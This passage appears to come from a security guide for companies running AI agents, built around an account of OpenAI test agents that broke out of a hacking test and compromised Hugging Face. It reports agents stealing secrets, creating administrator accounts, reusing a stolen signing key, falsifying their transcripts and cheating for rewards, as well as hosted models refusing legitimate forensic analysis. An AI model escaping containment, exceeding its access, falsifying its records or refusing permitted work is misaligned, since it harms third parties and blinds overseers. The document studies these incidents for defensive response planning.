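| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 9 days |
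| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link | About 4 days |
| Alert of 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Even during the shortest delay in the table, five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine outside their container and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

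### Missing records and missed meaning

A company needs more logging if it has no record of what an agent did, but more logging does little if staff saw the warning and misjudged it, or never passed it to someone who could act. Most of OpenAI's early failures were of the second kind. In June its responders had the right technical explanation and still let the run continue. They may have expected odd behaviour from agents in a hacking test, just as the company with 200 agents might ignore a coding agent that starts searching for access keys. In July other responders repaired the service, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating, or why it mattered.

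OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face itself. Wijk and colleagues later studied about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and reasoning, but nobody was using those transcripts to raise alarms at the time. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of such reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests.

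To tell these failures apart, a reviewer can ask of each harmful step whether a system recorded it, whether anything raised an alert, whether someone read the alert, and whether that person could stop the agent. The first "no" shows where to spend money. For the June alert, the first three answers are yes, so OpenAI needed a better rule for stopping a run more than it needed another sensor.

### Hugging Face's weekend

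The agents first obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on a Saturday and ran their own commands there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, after its staff had cut off network access. The agents were therefore active in Hugging Face's systems for almost 58 hours.

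Hugging Face uses a language model to separate important security alerts from routine ones, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with revealing the compromise by connecting several signals. Two later summaries of the company's own timeline are more critical. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says several tools produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised their priority during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. On either account, detection rules like those Elastic describes would have needed a way to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

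The signals were also weak. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Writing for the security training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. No legitimate task should touch a decoy, so any use of one is a strong signal.

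The company with 200 agents could add decoys to its customer database. If one record in 100 is fake, an agent that looks up 40 records at random will open at least one fake about a third of the time. A fake access key on a developer's laptop should work better, because an agent that searches the whole laptop for keys will probably find it.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed the attack. Its staff recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. Hugging Face used AI agents for the analysis, which it says took hours instead of the usual days.

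Part of this success was luck. The agents had used an outside server as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting the intrusion. Most companies can't expect to get an attacker's logs.

### When a hosted model refuses to help

Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to leading models hosted by other companies. According to noze, these were Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked many of the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

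The refusals could have left the investigation incomplete. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after using GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding. If it had stopped at the simple search, it might have left those secrets unchanged.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but it does not conclude that providers should remove safeguards from hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material.

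Tech Trenches objects that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to follow this advice because it hosts models as a business and had the hardware and engineers to set one up at short notice. A smaller company may find it easier to apply for vetted access to a hosted model. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for defenders, but applying takes too long during an attack. The company with 200 agents could apply now, then test the approved model by having it analyse a recorded attack. If the model refuses or misses important steps, the company can arrange help from an outside response firm that runs its own model.

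Whichever model it uses, the company should have a person check the findings against the original logs. Tech Trenches describes an experiment in which Cloudflare sent 18,400 requests to seven models and planted misleading comments in the code they examined. A few subtle comments could change the models' verdicts. With more than a thousand comments, some models' detection rates returned almost to normal because the repetition revealed the deception.

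### Three intrusions that Anthropic found later

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing partner. In each incident, the model then gained unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems.

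The State of AI reports that the earliest incidents were in April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed them. Anthropic began its review after 21 July and published the results on 30 July, so the oldest incident went undiscovered for between 82 and 120 days. OpenAI took only nine days to link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it had help because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it.

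The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents, or about one in every 23,500 runs reviewed. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare intrusions. It is better for a company to search all its records for one specific sign, such as a connection to an address outside the test.

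Responsibility was also divided. Anthropic supplied the model, Irregular ran the environment, and the damage was on somebody else's systems. The vendor-run support agent divides responsibility in a similar way, so the contract should specify who looks for unexpected connections.

### OpenAI's changes and its critics

Besides tightening isolation, OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to research tests and training. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

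This is the most useful of the changes because it reverses the decision that failed in June, when the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to let it continue, and they had already found evidence that something was. On 19 July, meeting the two time limits for notification and a decision would have paused the agents by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the 956 secrets. But some of the changes OpenAI lists as made are unfinished, including a system to shut down tests when nobody answers a page.

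OpenAI also claims that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' actions. It tested a feature of its coding product in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, and says the reviewer would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each recording it examined. It also says production software and instructions can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate in its research setup, and that its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

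These are OpenAI's own findings, made after it knew what had happened. It calls the first two preliminary and gives no false alarm rates. Another of its safeguards, which blocks dangerous hacking requests, would also have flagged ordinary ExploitGym answers, since the test consists of hacking. Responders could not have used an alert on every run to identify which agents had left the test environment.

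Wijk and colleagues did not check any of these claims. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their investigation did not cover its response or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover whether a developer's planned changes would address the root causes, which could take weeks or months.

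Other critics are more concerned with how OpenAI trained its models than with the alerts. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models had shared ways to hack and cheat during training, before the hacking test that OpenAI uses to explain the incident, and that OpenAI had trained them on that basis. OpenAI partly confirms this: it found that some models had earned rewards for cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. It plans to change both its training and its monitoring, but outsiders can't yet judge the results.

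Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing for defenders, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and a reader of his blog replied that intent would be hard to prove. So a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system can't assume that the lack of human intent will protect it, or that existing law clearly applies.

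### A procedure for the company with 200 agents

Suppose the mail service raises an alert at 2:20 a.m., six minutes after the support agent emails 40 customers' details to an outsider. The on-call analyst should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. The company can adopt OpenAI's rule and require a pause unless the analyst can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A mistaken six-hour pause would delay about 125 of the agent's 500 daily emails, which is a minor disruption. If stopping an agent could cause serious harm, the company should agree in advance on a narrower step, such as removing the agent's ability to change records.

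The company should not hand this decision to another AI agent yet. Tech Trenches cites a February 2026 study, OpenSec, in which GPT-5.2 took containment action in every test episode, with a false positive rate of 82.5%. Every model in the study identified the real threat when it acted, but the models often blocked harmless activity too. An AI system could prepare the evidence for the analyst who makes the decision.

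The vendor runs the support agent, but the analyst can still disable the agent's accounts in the company's own database and mail service. The procedure should also include the vendor's emergency number. Someone then has to check for other copies of the same agent. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but found another version still running six days later.

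Once the agent has stopped, the analyst should save the evidence before anyone restarts or rebuilds a system. For the support agent, the evidence is the ticket, the prompts, the tool calls, any stored memory, the model version, and the database and mail logs. The vendor has to suspend its normal log deletion. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only because its staff had kept files from the agents' outside account.

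Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with what the mail service or database recorded, because the agent may have falsified the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, where agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the two findings may concern different records.

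The company then has to cancel every credential the agent used or could have read, including active sessions. It also has to replace any signing key (a secret that a system uses to create valid logins) that the agent could have reached. On 19 July, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Cancelling the earlier accounts would not have prevented this. If an attacker controlled a whole machine, the company should rebuild it from a clean copy. Lee says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

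While one person replaces the keys, another can look for other victims. The search should cover any ticket with similar instructions and every email the support agent has ever sent to an address not on the customer's record. The team should also list every outside system the agent contacted. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing, so the company can't wait for complaints. The vendor should check whether its other customers received the same ticket.

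The company has to tell the 40 customers what information leaked and what they should do about it. It also has to contact the vendor and the owner of any outside system the agent entered, and decide with its lawyers whether to inform regulators and the police. The lawyers should list the legal deadlines before an incident so that nobody has to research them during one. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published its first account three days after the last recorded activity, while its review of customer data was still under way.

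Messages to other organisations should include details they can search for, such as times, server names, account names and fingerprints of exposed keys, but never the keys themselves. Comparing server names when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke on 17 July might have revealed the connection three days sooner, if Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's server in its logs.

The procedure also needs a condition for switching the agent back on. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found the July compromise, with the known flaw blocked, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Before restarting the support agent, the company should run the original ticket and several new versions of it against the test copy. The agent should stay off if the only change is a filter that matches the old wording.

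## Writing a security plan that expects to be revised

The company with 200 agents has to combine its decisions on inventory, testing, limits and response into one plan, without knowing what attackers will be able to do in two years. Three-year forecasts based on doubling times differ so much that a plan relying on one of them will probably be wrong. The company can instead separate the decisions it expects to keep from those it expects to change, and agree in advance what would lead it to change them.

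### What to keep, what to let expire and what to postpone

A lasting commitment is a rule the company could keep even after replacing every product it uses, such as "Every agent has its own account." "We scan tickets with this filter" isn't a lasting commitment because it depends on a particular product.

The filter is one of the controls that should have an expiry date. The company trusts it because of a test done on a particular day, and the date limits how long that test counts. The company also has to decide what happens if the date passes without a renewal. It is better to withdraw the access that the filter justified than to switch off the filter, which would leave the agent with less protection because of a missed review. If nobody has retested the filter by 30 June, for example, the support agent goes back to drafting replies for staff to send, which takes longer but doesn't make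 the agent less safe.

Some decisions can wait for a stated event. For example, the company might postpone buying a product advertised as recognising attacks by autonomous AI until the seller demonstrates it on a recorded intrusion. Postponing makes sense when better information is likely to arrive and waiting does little harm, so the company should not postpone its response to a leaked access key. Each postponed decision also needs a deadline, because the event may never happen.

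### Reviews by date and by trigger

If a change is equally likely on any day between two reviews, it goes unreviewed for half the interval on average and the whole interval at most. The average is six months with annual reviews and about six and a half weeks with quarterly ones. Suppose one of the company's agents switched to the new version of MCP on its release date, 28 July 2026, and the switch disabled the alarm that relied on session identifiers. A team that reviews its rules every January would find the problem after five months. With quarterly reviews, the team would find it on 1 October, after nine weeks.

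A trigger is an event that starts a review of the affected part of the plan, whatever the date. If triggers catch a share q of changes after a delay d, and the rest wait for a scheduled review at interval L, the average delay is q × d + (1 − q) × L/2. The table uses assumed values of 70% for q and one week for d.

| Scheduled reviews | Average delay without triggers | Average delay with triggers |
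|---|---|---|
| Annual | 26 weeks | 8.5 weeks |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| Monthly | 2.2 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

Triggers help most when scheduled reviews are rare, but they don't replace scheduled reviews. Annual reviews with these triggers are still slower to catch changes than quarterly reviews without any, and the triggers would have to catch 78% of changes to match quarterly reviews. Scheduled reviews also find gradual changes that no single event reveals, such as an agent gaining small permissions one at a time.

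Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, uses both methods. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so if it takes a long time to decide, the analysis is delayed without breaking the rule. A company should count the deadline from an event whose date other people can establish.

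| Trigger | Who watches for it | Deadline | What the company reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model or tool permission | The agent's owner | Before the change goes live | The agent's access and its last adaptive test |
| A new protocol version | The platform engineer | 30 days after release, and before any agent adopts it | Every rule that reads the protocol's fields |
| A published attack on a component in use | The security analyst | Two working days | Every agent that uses the component |
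| A failed test | The tester | The same day | The access that the failed control justified |
| A jump in measured capability | The head of security | Two weeks | Patching deadlines and the attacker assumed in tests |

The last trigger needs a precise definition, or staff will argue about whether a jump has happened. The company could say that one has happened when AISI reports either that a model has completed a simulated network no model had completed before, or that an open-weight model has matched the restricted model the company last used in its tests.

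Responding to triggers takes staff time. Suppose the company receives 120 relevant notices a year and spends 20 minutes on each, or about five working days. If one in ten leads to a two-day test, the tests take another 24 days. Without an up-to-date inventory, the work would take much longer, because the analyst would have to investigate attacks on software that the company may not use.

### A one-page plan

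The amounts below are invented, and a real company would choose its own.

> This AI agent security plan runs from 1 January to 31 December 2027, and the head of security owns it. Every agent has a named owner, and an agent without one loses its credentials after 14 days. The finance director, who owns no agents, approves any change that weakens a limit. Three commitments stay in place when the plan is revised. Each agent has its own account and only the access its task needs, an agent that reads outside text may send private data only to destinations approved for its task, and the on-call analyst may stop any agent without asking permission. The budget is $500,000, including a reserve of $100,000 that the head of security may spend only after a trigger. Any reserve left on 1 October pays for replacing shared keys. Contracts last one year at most, and vendors give 30 days' notice before replacing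 a model. The company may leave within 60 days if a vendor breaks that rule or doesn't fix a test failure within 30 days. A departing vendor hands over the logs, deletes the company's data and returns or cancels every key. The company runs the harmless ticket test and searches for unlisted agents every month, holds an unannounced drill in stopping an agent every quarter, and runs a full adaptive test every six months and after any change of model. It will decide whether the support agent may issue refunds after the agent passes an adaptive test with refunds enabled on the test copy, or on 30 September. It will decide whether to buy a separate monitoring product for agents after a seller reports the product's false alarm rate on the company's own recordings, or on 31 October.

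The plan's expiring controls fit in a short table.

| Control | Owner | Expiry date | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on support tickets | Security tester | 30 June 2027 | Staff send the agent's replies |
| Approval of each outside MCP server | Platform engineer | End of each quarter | The gateway blocks the server |
| Detection rules that read MCP fields | Security analyst | 30 April 2027 | Agents that depend on those rules lose access to customer records |
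| Exceptions to the policy | Whoever asked for the exception | 90 days after approval | The exception ends |

The detection rules expire a month after the target date for the next protocol version, 30 March 2027. If the maintainers move that date again, the company can move the expiry date too, but only after checking that the rules still work.

Limiting contracts to one year can cost more, because vendors often discount longer terms. Suppose a monitoring product costs $100,000 for one year, or $80,000 a year on a three-year contract that the company can't leave. If the company keeps the product for all three years, the longer contract saves $60,000. If it wants to leave after one year, the longer contract costs $140,000 more. If those are the only two outcomes, the one-year contract is cheaper on average when the chance of leaving after the first year is above 30%. The one-year contract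 seems a reasonable bet for a filter that may fail against the next attacker, but the longer one may be better for ordinary log storage.

Setting the reserve at a fifth of the budget is a matter of judgement. If nothing triggers spending during the year, then before cutting the reserve the company should check whether anyone was watching for the triggers.

### Measuring whether the plan works

The number of incidents is a poor measure, since a year with few incidents may mean that nobody attacked the company or that nobody noticed the attacks. Four other measures are more useful if the people who report them can't also decide what counts toward them.

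The company can calculate the share of its agents that are in the inventory by dividing the number listed by an estimate of the total. If the list has 180 agents and the estimate is 200, the share is 90%. A team can raise this share by searching less, because that lowers the estimate. To check for this, someone outside the team can install five harmless, unlisted agents each quarter and count how many the next search finds.

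To estimate the share of actions that staff can trace to an instruction, an analyst tries to find the text that led to each of 20 random actions from the mail service and the database. A second person should draw the sample, to keep the team from choosing easy actions, and check that each answer identifies a specific message or document rather than just "user request". The estimate will still be rough, since if the analyst traces 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

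When the company measures how long it takes to reach a decision on a published attack, it should start from the day of publication. If it starts when an analyst opens the report, unread reports never count as late. Staff can also shorten the average by rejecting difficult reports quickly, or by leaving them undecided, which keeps them out of the average. To catch this, the company can publish the age of its oldest undecided report beside the average and have someone re-examine a few rejections.

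Staff can make the time from an alert to a stopped agent look short by holding drills during working hours, setting the alarm to ring only for obvious cases, or stopping the clock when someone sends the stop command, even if the agent's access keys still work. An unannounced drill at night gives a more realistic result. The clock should run from the simulated harmful action until the database and the mail service reject the agent's next requests.

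### Legal and standards timetables

A company might prefer to wait for official rules, but the current timetables leave most of its decisions for 2027 unanswered.

| Rule or guidance | Timetable | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Systems for uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure |
| EU duties for high-risk systems inside products | From 2 August 2028 | Products such as lifts and toys |
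| Illinois safety law | In force 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Mainly large developers of frontier models |
| NIST control lists for agents | Proposed, with no publication date | Organisations that use one agent or several together |
| NIST guide to agent identity | In preparation | Agencies and companies that deploy agents |

The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the final vote to delay them. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* explains that the delay is meant to ensure technical standards and other support are ready before the rules apply. The support agent probably falls outside the listed uses, but an agent that ranks job applicants may fall within them. The company can treat each legal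 date as a trigger for reviewing the plan and check every quarter whether the date has changed. A delay would then change the paperwork without postponing security work that is needed anyway.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The invented company therefore has few duties under the law, but it could ask its vendor whether the underlying model's developer must be audited, and whether the results cover anything the support agent relies on.

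The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents. Many of the titles sound more ambitious than their contents because federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the agency's existing list of security controls to AI. NIST released the concept paper in August 2025. When it updated the project's page in October 2026, the control lists for single agents and groups of agents were still only proposed use cases.

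The work on identity is more immediately useful. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants every agent to have its own accountable identity, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The company can still adopt the first two as lasting commitments, because they don't depend on the guide's technical details. NIST (2026) has also published a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December 2026. The classification may give the company and its vendors shared terms for their contracts.

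Guidance can also be narrower than its title suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant action an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If the company copied that definition into its procedure, the malicious support ticket would not count as a control incident.

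The three agencies' category of near misses is worth borrowing because it covers events that posed a foreseeable risk of an incident but didn't become one. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The company could become a victim of someone else's agent, as Hugging Face did, so its plan should also cover attacks by agents it doesn't run.

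### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic changed its scaling policy as its models approached the capability levels that would trigger stricter safeguards. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to introduce those safeguards when a model reached a given level, and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment.

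Anthropic (2026) says its preset capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological knowledge tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic adds that governments acted slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that competition also mattered, since an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while rivals kept advancing quickly.

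Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces the regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress toward them.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund object that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, needs no outside review. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* cites Chris Painter of METR, who liked the emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small, reasonable-sounding steps add up to a dangerous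 result. According to Engadget's headline, the change followed pressure from the Pentagon. Anthropic's account doesn't mention that pressure, and the timing alone doesn't show that it played a part.

The rewrite also has a reasonable defence. Williams and Freund note that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards, and that Anthropic kept its existing protections. They became more positive about the rewrite because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he too thinks breaking them openly is better than breaking them silently.

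Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require a very expensive response. The owner of a profitable support agent has a similar reason to want an easy test if failing it means a shutdown, so someone else should write and judge the test. A milder first response, such as having staff send the replies, also makes it easier to report a failure honestly.

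### Tired staff and weakened rules

Constant revision can exhaust the people who do it and make their work worse. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months but found that this left too little time for thorough tests and better methods. It once finished its evaluations three days late, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Kyle Hanslovan of Huntress, who had worried about whiplash, also told Axios that plans for AI should never have run longer than six months. These are two companies' accounts of their own experience, but they suggest that quarterly reviews are a sensible place to start.

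The workload also depends on how much each review covers. In the sample plan, the monthly tickets, monthly searches and four drills might take half a day each, the quarterly reviews two days each and the two scheduled adaptive tests five days each, for a total of 32 days a year. Adding the 29 days for triggers brings the total to 61 days, a little over a quarter of one person's working year. If two successive reviews of a control change nothing, the company can double the time between reviews of that control and keep its trigger.

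Another danger is that people will use flexible rules to get whatever they want. A sales manager with a deadline can usually explain why an agent needs one more permission. The company can guard against this by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, the head of security can tighten a limit the same day, but loosening it requires a written reason, the finance director's approval and an end date. Anthropic likewise requires its board to approve changes to its policy, and it publishes a list of the differences. Outsiders can use that list to find rules that have been weakened, though it doesn't prevent the weakening.

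Small revisions can add up to a large change that is easy to miss. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy. The last one guaranteed the fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from the public version. Each change came with a reason, and a reader who compared only neighbouring versions might find nothing alarming. At its yearly review, a company should therefore compare its current security plan with the one from the previous January and list every agent that can now do something it couldn't do then.
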